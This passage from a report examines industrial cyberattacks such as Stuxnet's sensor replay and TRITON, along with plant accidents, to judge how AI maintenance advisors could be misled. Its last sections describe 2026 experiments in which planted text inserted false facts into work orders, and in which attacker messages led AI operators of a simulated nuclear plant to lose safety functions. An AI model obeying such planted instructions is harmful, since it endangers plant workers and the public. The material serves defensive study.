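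A Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's conclusion that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. CERT Polska's analysis doesn't cover how a successful attack on the large plant would have affected its heating customers. Ormiston (2026) reports in *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* that up to half a million people could have lost heating. In July 2026 the EU and Britain formally blamed the signals intelligence arm of Russia's security service, the FSB, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska's later account of the attack on the smaller plant names no culprit, although the attackers reached that plant through one of the wind farms.

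### Normal readings from machines under attack

Stuxnet was malware built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall rotor to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier, and Natanz ran thousands of them in groups of 164. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical analysis by a control system security specialist, shows that Stuxnet involved two different attacks. The popular account, in which Stuxnet showed the operators normal readings while it destroyed their machines, merges the two.

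The earlier attack, whose code was submitted to a virus-scanning site in 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The operators' screens and any software alarms would have received the replayed values, as would the plant's own control program, which kept running but no longer controlled the valves. The protection system at Natanz was supposed to relieve excess pressure automatically, so the false readings would have disabled a safeguard as well as deceiving the staff. It is not publicly known whether this attack damaged anything.

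The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. About once a month, it either drove them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute towards 84,600 for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. This version had no replay, but it suspended the normal control program, so the speed values stored in the controller stopped updating. A screen that displayed them would have shown the last values from before the attack, which would have looked correct because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. Langner couldn't establish whether the staff had such a screen.

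The evidence that Stuxnet deceived people comes from its code and from what is known about the plant. This is good evidence of what the attackers intended and what the equipment would have displayed, but weaker evidence of what the operators at Natanz saw or thought.

The damage is also uncertain. Using reports from international nuclear inspectors, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. In one unit, 11 of 18 groups were disconnected by February 2010. Officials close to the inspectors said this type of centrifuge normally broke at rates of up to 10% a year. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose about 870 a year, so losing 1,000 within a few months would be unusual.

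Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the centrifuge failures. Badly made parts could have caused them, though that wouldn't explain why the machines took so long to break. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

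The attackers' restraint helped limit the harm. Langner argues that they could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once but chose to wear out the rotors so that they would break early, because mass destruction would have revealed the attack. The later version also left the protection system working, so the plant could isolate broken centrifuges and keep running. Langner also thinks that experienced staff could have noticed the attack by taking off their ear protection and hearing 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

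Of the six cases, Stuxnet is the most relevant to a model that estimates remaining useful life. Such a model would have received normal pressures or a normal speed and would probably have predicted a normal life for rotors that were wearing out fast. Software should be able to detect an exact 21-second loop easily, because the noise in real sensor readings varies slightly every time, but only if someone has built in that check. The frozen rotor speed would be harder to detect, because a healthy machine gives nearly the same reading. An instrument with no connection to the infected controller, such as a microphone or a vibration sensor, would have been more useful in both attacks.

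The plant's failure records would also have misled an advisor after the attack. They would have shown centrifuges breaking without any abnormal reading beforehand, and staff who already considered the machines unreliable could have blamed the breakages on that. A model trained on those records could learn that these centrifuges fail without warning, and it would then treat damage from later attacks as ordinary failures.

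### An attack on the last automatic safeguard

The TRITON attack of 2017 was the first publicly known attempt to tamper with a safety instrumented system, the layer that would shut down the reactor in the two-pump plant. The attackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them.

Each controller ran its program on several processors and checked them against each other. The attackers made a mistake that caused this check to fail, so the controllers shut the process down, as designed, in June 2017 and again in August. The staff saw the plant stop although its temperatures and pressures were normal. After the June shutdown, they and the controllers' manufacturer looked for an ordinary fault, and the plant went back into production. Investigators found the malware only after the August shutdown.

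The measured consequences were two unplanned shutdowns and lost production. Public accounts mention no injuries, explosion or gas release. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had stopped the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced charges against an employee of a Russian military research institute. Prosecutors alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally. No court has tested that allegation, but it is consistent with the choice of target, since an attacker who only wanted to stop production had easier ways to do it.

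The plant's safety controllers also had a simple physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but it was set to allow them. The relief disk at T2 Laboratories was also in place but had the wrong setting.

Suppose a safety system fails to act in one out of 100 emergencies, and a relief valve independently fails equally often. Both fail in one emergency out of 10,000. If an attacker has secretly disabled the safety system, the plant depends on the relief valve alone, and the figure rises to one in 100. Nothing unusual happens until the next emergency, so the staff have no reason to think their risk has changed.

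Bad maintenance advice is tolerable partly because the safety system protects the plant when the advice is wrong. After TRITON, a plant shouldn't assume it has that protection when deciding how much freedom to give an advisor. The June shutdown offers a more practical lesson for advisors. If an advisor had classified it as an equipment fault and recommended a replacement part, it would have agreed with the experts on site, and the attackers would still have had access to the system.

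### Breakers in Ukraine and a set point in Florida

Some attackers do not try to hide the effects of their attacks. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, large switches that disconnect part of the grid. According to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme that studies attacks on operational technology (OT), they did this at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

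The attackers put more effort into slowing the repairs. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* describes how they erased computers, disabled communication devices at substations and scheduled the backup power for some servers to disconnect. In one case they also blocked a company's call centre with thousands of phone calls, so that customers couldn't report outages. This crude form of suppression cut the company off from a source of information outside its own computers.

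Operators restored service within several hours by switching to manual operation. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, rates the effect as low nationally because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's customers. The effect on the three companies was much more serious, and they were still working under constraints when the American investigators published their findings two months later.

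The American team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but couldn't examine the technical evidence independently. The interviews and documents were consistent with each other, and the outage is beyond doubt. Exactly what the attackers did inside each network is less certain.

An AI advisor would have made little difference in Ukraine, because the attackers could open the breakers themselves and had no need to persuade anyone to do it. Staff limited the harm by operating equipment by hand, which they still knew how to do. This supports the warning by CISA and ASD's ACSC that staff at plants that rely on AI may lose the skills to run them without it.

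The Oldsmar incident was also visible as it happened, at least in the original account. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the town's water treatment plant reportedly watched the pointer move across the screen and raise the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that waterworks add in small amounts to control acidity. The county sheriff said that an intruder had changed it from 100 parts per million to 11,100, and that the operator had immediately reversed the change. The drinking water was unaffected. CyOTE (2025) treats the event as an attack. It also cites officials who said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the water supply, and that the plant had alarms and redundant safeguards to warn staff of dangerous chemical levels.

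In 2023, the man who had been Oldsmar's city manager during the incident said that the FBI had found no sign of outside access, and that the employee praised for catching the intruder had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident. Its statement does not establish that the employee made the change, but it is reason enough to leave Oldsmar out of any count of confirmed attacks.

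If the city manager is right that someone at Oldsmar was correcting their own mistake, the case provides no evidence about how well operators spot an intruder, though people often cite it as proof that an alert operator can stop an attack. The alarms and the slow effect on the water supply would have helped in either case. So would a fixed limit that blocks any set point a hundred times the normal dose, regardless of who entered it. An AI advisor reading the plant's records couldn't have told an attack from a typing error by the number alone, because the recorded change would have been the same.

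### AI as the attacker's tool

In August 2026 American agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family that includes the controllers at Natanz and some of those at the smaller Polish heating plant. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, and the targeted models include safety controllers. The attackers are using AI as a tool, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone can manipulate an AI advisor. It matters because more people can now attempt an attack on a plant. The agencies write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to produce working attack scripts. Boden had spent about two years on the Maroochy project, and Stuxnet's makers had specialists in industrial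 controllers, but people with much less experience can now get usable code. They would still need to know how a particular plant works to cause a specific kind of damage unnoticed, although simply stopping a badly protected controller takes far less knowledge. The agencies believe that the attackers are so far exploring targets and preparing. They describe no physical damage and don't estimate how many groups are involved. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, argues that the main remedy is still to keep attackers from reaching critical systems. That seems right, since a controller that nobody can reach from the internet is protected from such scripts whether or not AI wrote them.

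### What an advisor would have read

None of these investigations mentions an AI advisor, but they contain enough detail to infer roughly what input one would have received. For each case, the table lists the inferred input and a source of information that could have corrected it.

| Case | What an advisor would have received | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy | Missing alarms, lost contact with stations, repair notes blaming the installation | A visit to the station and a recording of the radio traffic |
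| Stuxnet, earlier version | Recorded normal pressures in a loop | A pressure gauge with no connection to the infected controllers |
| Stuxnet, later version | A constant, normal rotor speed, if the plant recorded it | The noise of the centrifuges |
| Ukraine | Open breakers, then gaps where substations had lost contact | Phone calls from customers and visits to the substations |
| TRITON | Normal process readings and an unexplained shutdown | A comparison of the safety controllers' programs with a trusted copy |
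| Oldsmar | A true record of a dangerous set point | Records of who had been connected at the time |
| Poland, smaller plant | Stopped controllers during a contractor's visit | Network logs and news of attacks elsewhere |

In most rows, the correction comes from a source a maintenance advisor wouldn't normally read. Giving the advisor access to more of the plant's ordinary records wouldn't have helped much, because the attackers had corrupted those records or the staff had already misread the situation. Having a person inspect the machine, or reading an instrument on a separate circuit, adds more than supplying more old work orders.

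When these attackers deceived staff, they did so mainly by hiding information. They silenced alarms at Maroochy, supplied normal readings at Natanz and blocked phone calls in Ukraine. They did not trick technicians into doing harmful work on a healthy machine in any of the six cases. Hiding information is therefore the better-supported concern for AI advisors too. The cases don't rule out other kinds of harm, because attackers who could send commands directly had little reason to go through a technician. An attacker who could reach only the advisor would have more reason to do so.

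### Why the public record is incomplete

Case reports show that attackers have caused physical harm through control systems and that competent staff have mistaken attacks for ordinary faults, but they can't show how often either happens. To calculate a rate, researchers would need the number of attacks, including failed ones, and the number of exposed plants, and nobody has published reliable figures for either. A task committee of water engineers wrote *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) partly because no comprehensive public collection existed. It covers 15 disclosed, documented and malicious incidents, so it couldn't have included attacks that utilities kept quiet or mistook for faults.

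Luck had a lot to do with which of the six cases became public. Police found Boden with the equipment in the car. The later version of Stuxnet spread widely enough for a small Belarusian company to notice it, and Langner thinks the earlier, stealthier version might never have been discovered if its makers hadn't left parts of it in the later one. The smaller Polish plant would probably still be blaming its contractor if nothing else had happened in Poland that day. Undiscovered attacks are likely to be quieter, more like suppression than a blackout. That is a reason to take suppression seriously, but not evidence that many such attacks exist.

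The cases also do not show how an AI advisor would have behaved. At Natanz, an advisor might have accepted the false readings and recommended no action, or noticed that rotors were failing faster than their readings could explain. At Maroochy, it might have blamed the installation for even longer than the staff did, or connected faults at different stations that individual technicians saw only one at a time. Its behaviour would depend on the model, its data and how the plant had set it up, so only tests of real advisors can settle the question. Case reports are more useful for understanding how people and equipment respond to false information, and the records of accidents are better than those of attacks for this purpose.

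## Accident investigations: false readings, alarm floods and maintenance errors

After an accident, investigators can usually question the staff and test the instruments, and nobody has tried to hide what happened. Official investigators examined five accidents in detail: Texas City (2005), Buncefield (2005), Three Mile Island (1979), Milford Haven (1994) and Piper Alpha (1988). None involved an attacker or an AI advisor.

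### Level readings that hid an overflow

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the tower while little or none came out. The level instrument covered only a five-foot range near the bottom, and the liquid soon rose far above that range. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares the level on the operators' screen with the actual level, which investigators worked out afterwards.

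| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| About 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The instrument measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a weight hanging in it. Once the liquid covered the weight, adding more didn't change the reading. The reading fell because a furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that the instrument wasn't calibrated for this liquid's density.

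The operator at the control board trusted the reading because the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. The operator also knew the outlet valve was closed, and had closed it partly because of a misunderstanding about where the liquid should go. When the pressure rose, the crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier startups. The only supervisor with experience of this unit had left that morning for a family emergency. The operators were probably also tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

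Several protection layers had already failed. The first high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., when the night shift filled the tower past the alarm level, as crews often did. A second, separate alarm never sounded, and nobody wrote a work order because nobody noticed. The sight glass that workers could have used to check the level had been too dirty to read for several years. The relief valves opened, but they released the liquid into a drum that was too small and vented to the open air instead of a flare. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary offices close to the drum, and injured 180. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

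The operator had started to reopen the outlet at 12:42 p.m., half an hour before the tower overflowed. By then, this temporarily made things worse, because the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming liquid in a heat exchanger and made the contents expand faster. Draining the tower would have been good advice two hours earlier, but an advisor that misunderstands the state of a plant can recommend such an action at the wrong time.

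In December of the same year, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. According to *Buncefield*, a joint account by HSE and the Environment Agency, the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while petrol kept arriving by pipeline. The gauge's three alarms all depended on the frozen reading, so none of them sounded. The supervisors relied on those alarms to tell them when to act. They had no display of the pipeline's flow, so they didn't know that it had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. Even at the lower rate, about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have arrived between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing at 5:37.

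A separate switch should have stopped the filling automatically, but it worked only if a padlock held its test lever in the right position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6 a.m. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

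The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor. They didn't enter these failures in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. A supervisor who had seen the gauge stick once or twice could reasonably treat it as a nuisance, but anyone who had known about all 14 failures should have stopped trusting it.

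### Valves that were not in the position displayed

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened on 28 March 1979 to lower the pressure and then failed to close. Water escaped for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant had installed the light after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier.

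Emergency pumps started automatically and sent cooling water to the reactor. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the cooling system and worried that the whole system was filling up. Acting on this false belief, they disabled a working protection layer by cutting the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have been safe, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

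Before the accident began, someone had also left the valves closed on the emergency water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Two warning lights could have revealed this, according to the commission's account quoted in Physics Today, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Staff took eight minutes to find the closed valves. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind.

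*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) lists no deaths or injuries. The plant's remaining barriers kept almost all of the radioactive iodine inside. The commission estimated the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, which never ran again, and more if they couldn't.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how the control system at the Welsh refinery showed a valve as open when it was shut on 24 July 1994. The operators therefore had reason to think that liquid was leaving a vessel that was filling up. A lightning storm had disturbed the refinery that morning, and they spent hours trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Their screens gave them no overview of the process. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, they received 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half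 seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms at that rate, so the alarms were no longer useful as a layer of protection.

The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which was meant to burn off gas. The refinery had modified that system without assessing the consequences, and the system could no longer remove large amounts of liquid quickly. A corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable material. The explosion caused 26 minor injuries and damage of about £48 million.

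### A pump without its relief valve

Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that was mainly propane. One normally ran while the other was on standby. On 6 July 1988, workers had isolated pump A for maintenance. According to IChemE, they had also removed its relief valve under a separate work permit and almost certainly covered the opening with a metal disc, which nobody tested for leaks. Pump B stopped at about 9:45 p.m.

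The operators knew that pump A was out of service. But its repair hadn't started and the fault wasn't serious, so Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha* calls it reasonable that they considered restarting it. They didn't know that the relief valve was missing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, traced this to poor shift handover and poor use of the permit system, as The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* reports. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* adds that the disc fitted in the valve's place wasn't readily visible from the pump.

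The inquiry found that the restart most likely forced condensate out around the disc. As little as 30 kilograms, released over 30 seconds, could have caused the first explosion. Most of the alternatives were much less likely. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* points out that little physical evidence remained and that none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the cause is less certain than in the other four accidents.

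The platform's fire protection was also in poor condition. The crew kept the diesel fire pumps on manual during diving operations, despite a recommendation to change this. Even if the pumps had run, scale would have blocked many of the water outlets, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). The fire spread to the gas pipelines, and 165 of the 226 people on board died, along with two rescuers, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*.

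### Suppression, hazardous work and faulty maintenance

Most of the accidents involved more than one of the three harmful results that could follow from manipulating an advisor.

| Accident | Suppression | Needless or hazardous work | The right work, done wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Nobody drained the tower or stopped the feed in time | Staff started the unit with faulty instruments | |
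| Buncefield | Filling continued after the gauge stuck | | Workers tested the switch and left it inoperable |
| Three Mile Island | Nobody isolated the leaking valve for over two hours | Operators cut back the emergency cooling | Someone left the emergency water valves closed |
| Milford Haven | The unit kept running when it needed a shutdown | | |
| Piper Alpha | | Operators restarted a pump that had no relief valve | Workers left a disc that wasn't leak-tight |

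Suppression occurred in four of the five accidents, and hiding information was also the usual method in the attack cases. Five famous accidents are too few to show how common suppression is in general. They do provide good evidence for the other two kinds of harm, which the attack cases did not. At Piper Alpha and Three Mile Island, staff themselves took a dangerous step because they were wrong about the equipment's condition. At Buncefield, the faulty maintenance went unnoticed until the gauge failed as well.

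### From accidents to attacks

If supervisors at Buncefield kept filling a tank because its gauge reading had frozen, an attacker who froze the reading could have caused the same overflow without controlling the pipeline. Wrong information can therefore be enough to cause a disaster when the other protection layers are weak.

The accidents are much less useful for estimating how often such manipulation would work, because investigators seldom write reports about false readings that did no damage. Two of these investigations do mention some harmless failures. Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times, but the tank overflowed only once. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, as happened later at Three Mile Island. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% power, and staff closed a backup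 valve after about 20 minutes. The incident had no serious consequences. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a single false reading is more likely to cause a nuisance than an explosion.

An attacker would also need the other layers to be weak at the right time. The weaknesses in these accidents mostly came from years of neglect, and they don't show that an outsider could produce several on purpose. TRITON's makers reached one safety system but shut the plant down by mistake. An attacker could instead look for a plant where the safeguards had already failed, but such failures may be hard to detect. At Buncefield, even the staff didn't know that the switch was inoperable.

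On the other hand, an attacker, unlike a faulty gauge, can choose the moment and keep trying. We can't tell from the accident record which of these differences matters more, but it does show that repairing sight glasses, alarms and backup switches protects a plant against both accidents and attacks.

### What a sound advisor could have noticed

A good AI advisor could have prevented the Texas City explosion with simple arithmetic, so these accidents don't show that an advisor would have made matters worse. The instruments showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, and probably nothing was leaving, but even by these figures the tower was gaining more than 600 barrels an hour, so its level could not have been falling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the control room display for not making this imbalance clear. A fixed program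 could also do the calculation, and would be easier to test than a language model.

The Buncefield depot may already have had a program that checked tank levels against filling data. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two didn't match. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar function as already installed, but apparently not set up correctly for the tank that overflowed, and not used as intended. If so, the depot's problem was getting people to use a tool they had, and an AI advisor could have gone unused in the same way.

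An advisor that relied on written records would have done worse. Before the Texas City startup, staff had reported faults in the level instrument, the sight glass and a pressure valve, which justified recommending a delay. But the startup procedure required staff to correct unsafe conditions first, and a trainee had signed off that step on a supervisor's instructions. The advisor would have had to decide whether to believe the fault reports or the signature. Past practice wouldn't have helped, because most of the unit's 19 startups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedures. A model trained on them could easily have learned that a nearly full level reading and rapid heating were normal.

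Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer who had seen what happened at Davis-Besse wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions to keep the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that no new instructions followed. An AI advisor with access to that memo might have warned the operators not to cut the flow, but the memo had not been sent to the plant.

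At Milford Haven, software that grouped the 275 alarms by likely cause could have given the operators time to think, provided it didn't hide the alarm they needed. It would also have had to compare the valve's displayed position with the measured flow, because the displayed position was wrong.

Piper Alpha is perhaps the best case for an AI advisor, because the platform's paperwork already showed that the relief valve had been removed. Software that checked every open permit for a pump before a restart could have found this. It would have needed a correct record of which valve protected which pump, and the operators would have had to consult the software before restarting pump A.

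## Experiments with misleading text in documents and messages

The permits at Piper Alpha were accurate but badly organised, whereas an attacker would try to falsify the records an AI advisor reads or insert instructions into them. Two research groups published experiments on such attacks in 2026. One planted text in industrial documents, and the other sent misleading messages to AI operators running a simulated nuclear plant. Both groups' attacks sometimes worked, but results varied widely with the model and the kind of attack. Neither group tested a commercial maintenance advisor or worked in a real plant.

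### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives one long piece of text and predicts what comes next, a word or part of a word at a time. When a planner asks about pump A, the advisor's software assembles that text from the developer's instructions, the planner's question and passages from manuals and old work orders. The software puts labels between these parts, but the labels are only more text. Developers also train the model to follow instructions from the developer and the user, and to treat everything else as information. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a retrieved document, but it still might.

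A program can send a database its command and the customer's data separately, so the database still treats a customer name containing a command as a name. Language models have no separate channel for data. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) review 78 papers on attacks and defences and trace prompt injection to this lack of separation. They attribute part of the effect to attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next prediction. The contributions are weights that add up to one, so a planted passage that attracts more weight leaves less for the developer's instructions.

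Misleading text is harder to guard against in maintenance documents because they consist largely of instructions. The advisor should tell the technician to replace a seal after 8,000 hours if the manual requires it, and should use the corrected figure if the manufacturer later issues one. A developer therefore can't just tell the model to ignore any instruction in a document.

Wang and colleagues found that many defences against misleading text had done well in earlier tests by discarding the material the AI system was supposed to read. That works when the user's request contains everything the system needs, but a maintenance advisor has to rely on what it reads. None of the eight defences the team tested combined trustworthy protection, useful work and speed, and some cost up to three times as much to run as the unprotected system.

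### How documents reach an advisor

Somebody at the plant usually uploads each manual only once. The software cuts the manual into short passages and retrieves the ones that best match a planner's question. One altered passage could therefore affect the answers about a type of pump for years. But a manual comes from a known manufacturer, and the plant can compare its copy with the original.

Vendor notices arrive more often, by email or through a supplier's website. Many change an earlier instruction, such as how often to replace a bearing, so a surprising change isn't suspicious in itself.

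Technicians' notes, some written by outside contractors, probably get the least scrutiny. An odd sentence wouldn't stand out in records as full of jargon and gaps as the ones Zhou and Patel worked with.

Wang and colleagues class the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They class stored reference documents as partly trusted because most studies assume nobody has tampered with them. A maintenance database may hold both the manufacturer's manual and a contractor's note. Unless the advisor's software records who wrote each passage, the model has little basis for relying on one more than the other.

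An outsider who plants text can't be sure that the advisor will ever retrieve it. Experiments on documents usually skip retrieval and give the planted text directly to the model, so their success rates apply only to text that the advisor has already retrieved.

### False facts in work orders

In November 2026, three engineers at Purdue University published the most relevant experiment so far. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five language models carry out six industrial document tasks:

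- describing a product in a standard digital format
- summarising hazards from a supplier's safety data sheet
- writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting data from suppliers' offers
- writing quality inspection reports
- classifying goods for customs

The researchers planted text to make the model do one of five things: disregard part of its instructions, leave out information, replace a true fact with a false one, break the required format, or reveal something it should have withheld. They put the text either in the source document or in the prompt, the request that the software sends to the model. A program then searched each output for markers, which are words or values that should appear only if the attack worked.

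The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. The rate for maintenance work orders was 64%, but it varied widely with the attacker's aim. Planted text meant to make the model include a false fact succeeded in 97% of work order trials, the highest rate for any task. Attempts to make the model leave something out succeeded in 27% of work order trials, compared with 78% for quality inspection reports.

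The low rate for omissions does not show that a maintenance advisor is safe from suppression, the more worrying kind of attack, because an attacker can prevent a repair without deleting anything. If the work order for pump A gives a normal vibration level instead of a high one, the planner has no reason to hurry.

Watson and colleagues suggest that false facts work so well because a request to correct a fact looks like normal use. This seems plausible, since people at a plant correct each other's figures all the time and a model that refused every correction would be useless. Watson and colleagues recommend that software compare several sources before it puts a fact into a document. This would help if the sources are independent, but less so if they all come from the same altered manual.

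Attack success varied more between models than between tasks. Three small models that anyone can download did worst, with attacks succeeding in 89.7% of trials against Qwen2.5 7B, 85.5% against Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% against Mistral 7B. The rate was 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic. Four of the five attack aims each succeeded against the Claude model in 5% of trials or fewer, but the fifth, getting it to accept a false fact, succeeded in 45%. GPT-4o accepted the false fact every time.

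For work orders, the Claude model must have done much worse than its average. The total of 3,000 trials implies 100 attempts to insert a false fact in a work order, or 20 for each model, and 97 of them succeeded. Even if all three failures were with the Claude model, the attack worked on it 17 times out of 20. A plant that chose this model for its overall rate of 10.7% would underestimate the risk from false facts in work orders.

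Misleading text succeeded in 57.0% of trials when placed in the source document and in 73.2% when placed in the prompt. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to planted manuals and notes. An attacker who can add text to the prompt has probably already broken into the advisor's software or tricked an employee into pasting the text, and might have easier ways to interfere. Both methods succeeded most often when the aim was to introduce false facts.

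### Problems with the document experiment

Watson and colleagues report 3,000 trials, but the design they describe has 4,500 combinations (two delivery methods, five aims, three variants of each text, five models, six tasks and five documents per task). Two variants instead of three would give exactly 3,000. The published percentages are consistent with 3,000 trials, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the description. The mismatch is still a reason to check the published code before relying on the finer details.

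The paper also calls the Claude model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the list of models but Claude Sonnet 5 in the results. This matters because Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. If the experiment used Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 might do better, but if it used Sonnet 5, the high rate for false facts is more troubling.

Three of the five models are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the average of 65.1% mostly reflects models that a company would be unwise to choose for this work today. Some plants may still prefer a small model that runs on their own computers. Without the three small models, the average falls to about 33%.

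Counting markers is quick and consistent, but it can misclassify a useful answer. In one procurement task, the Claude model used the true price and warned that the document contained a suspicious instruction, but the warning also mentioned the false price. A program that searched the whole output for the false price would count this as a success for the attacker, even though the warning would help a buyer who read it. The Claude model's 45% for false facts could therefore be too high, depending on how the program handled such warnings. In another case, however, the model warned about a confidential reference number and repeated the number in the warning, which was a real leak.

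The researchers also ran 150 trials without an attack but didn't check whether those outputs were correct. Ordinary errors probably don't explain the results, because a model would seldom produce the attacker's chosen marker by accident. But without that check, it's impossible to tell how many bad work orders a plant would have had anyway.

Language models wrote the source documents, and the researchers edited them for realism. Real maintenance files are longer and messier. An inserted sentence might have less influence among hundreds of others, or it might be harder for a model to recognise as out of place, so the experiment may overstate or understate the effect. The experiment provides good evidence that inserted text can change a draft work order, but it does not show whether a plant would act on the change, because no planner read the finished orders.

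### AI operators in a simulated control room

The second experiment, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026), comes closer to physical consequences because it let language models run a simulated nuclear power plant. These AI operators could change the state of the plant, which is more control than any maker describes its maintenance product as having. The team came from AIM Intelligence, a Korean company, and KAERI, a Korean nuclear research institute.

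Five AI operators worked together. A senior operator made the final decisions, two others handled the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator carried out minor tasks, and a safety advisor reviewed decisions. Within each run, one language model played all five roles. The attacker, also a language model, could write as an outsider, pose as a manager or maintenance worker, send notices and draft procedures as a supplier, or speak through a compromised AI assistant that the operators consulted. It could send up to ten messages and received a short summary of the effect after each one.

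An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as control of the nuclear reaction or removal of heat from the core. The simulator calculated this from pressures, temperatures and other values. This is a better measure than markers because it doesn't count it as a failure when a model only writes something alarming.

To compare four models fairly, the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against each of them.

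| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Share of 149 | Sessions that only this model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

At least one of the four models failed in each of 50 sessions, but they never all failed in the same session. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely separate weaknesses. They suggest that a panel of different models that acts only if all agree could have stopped every attack in this set.

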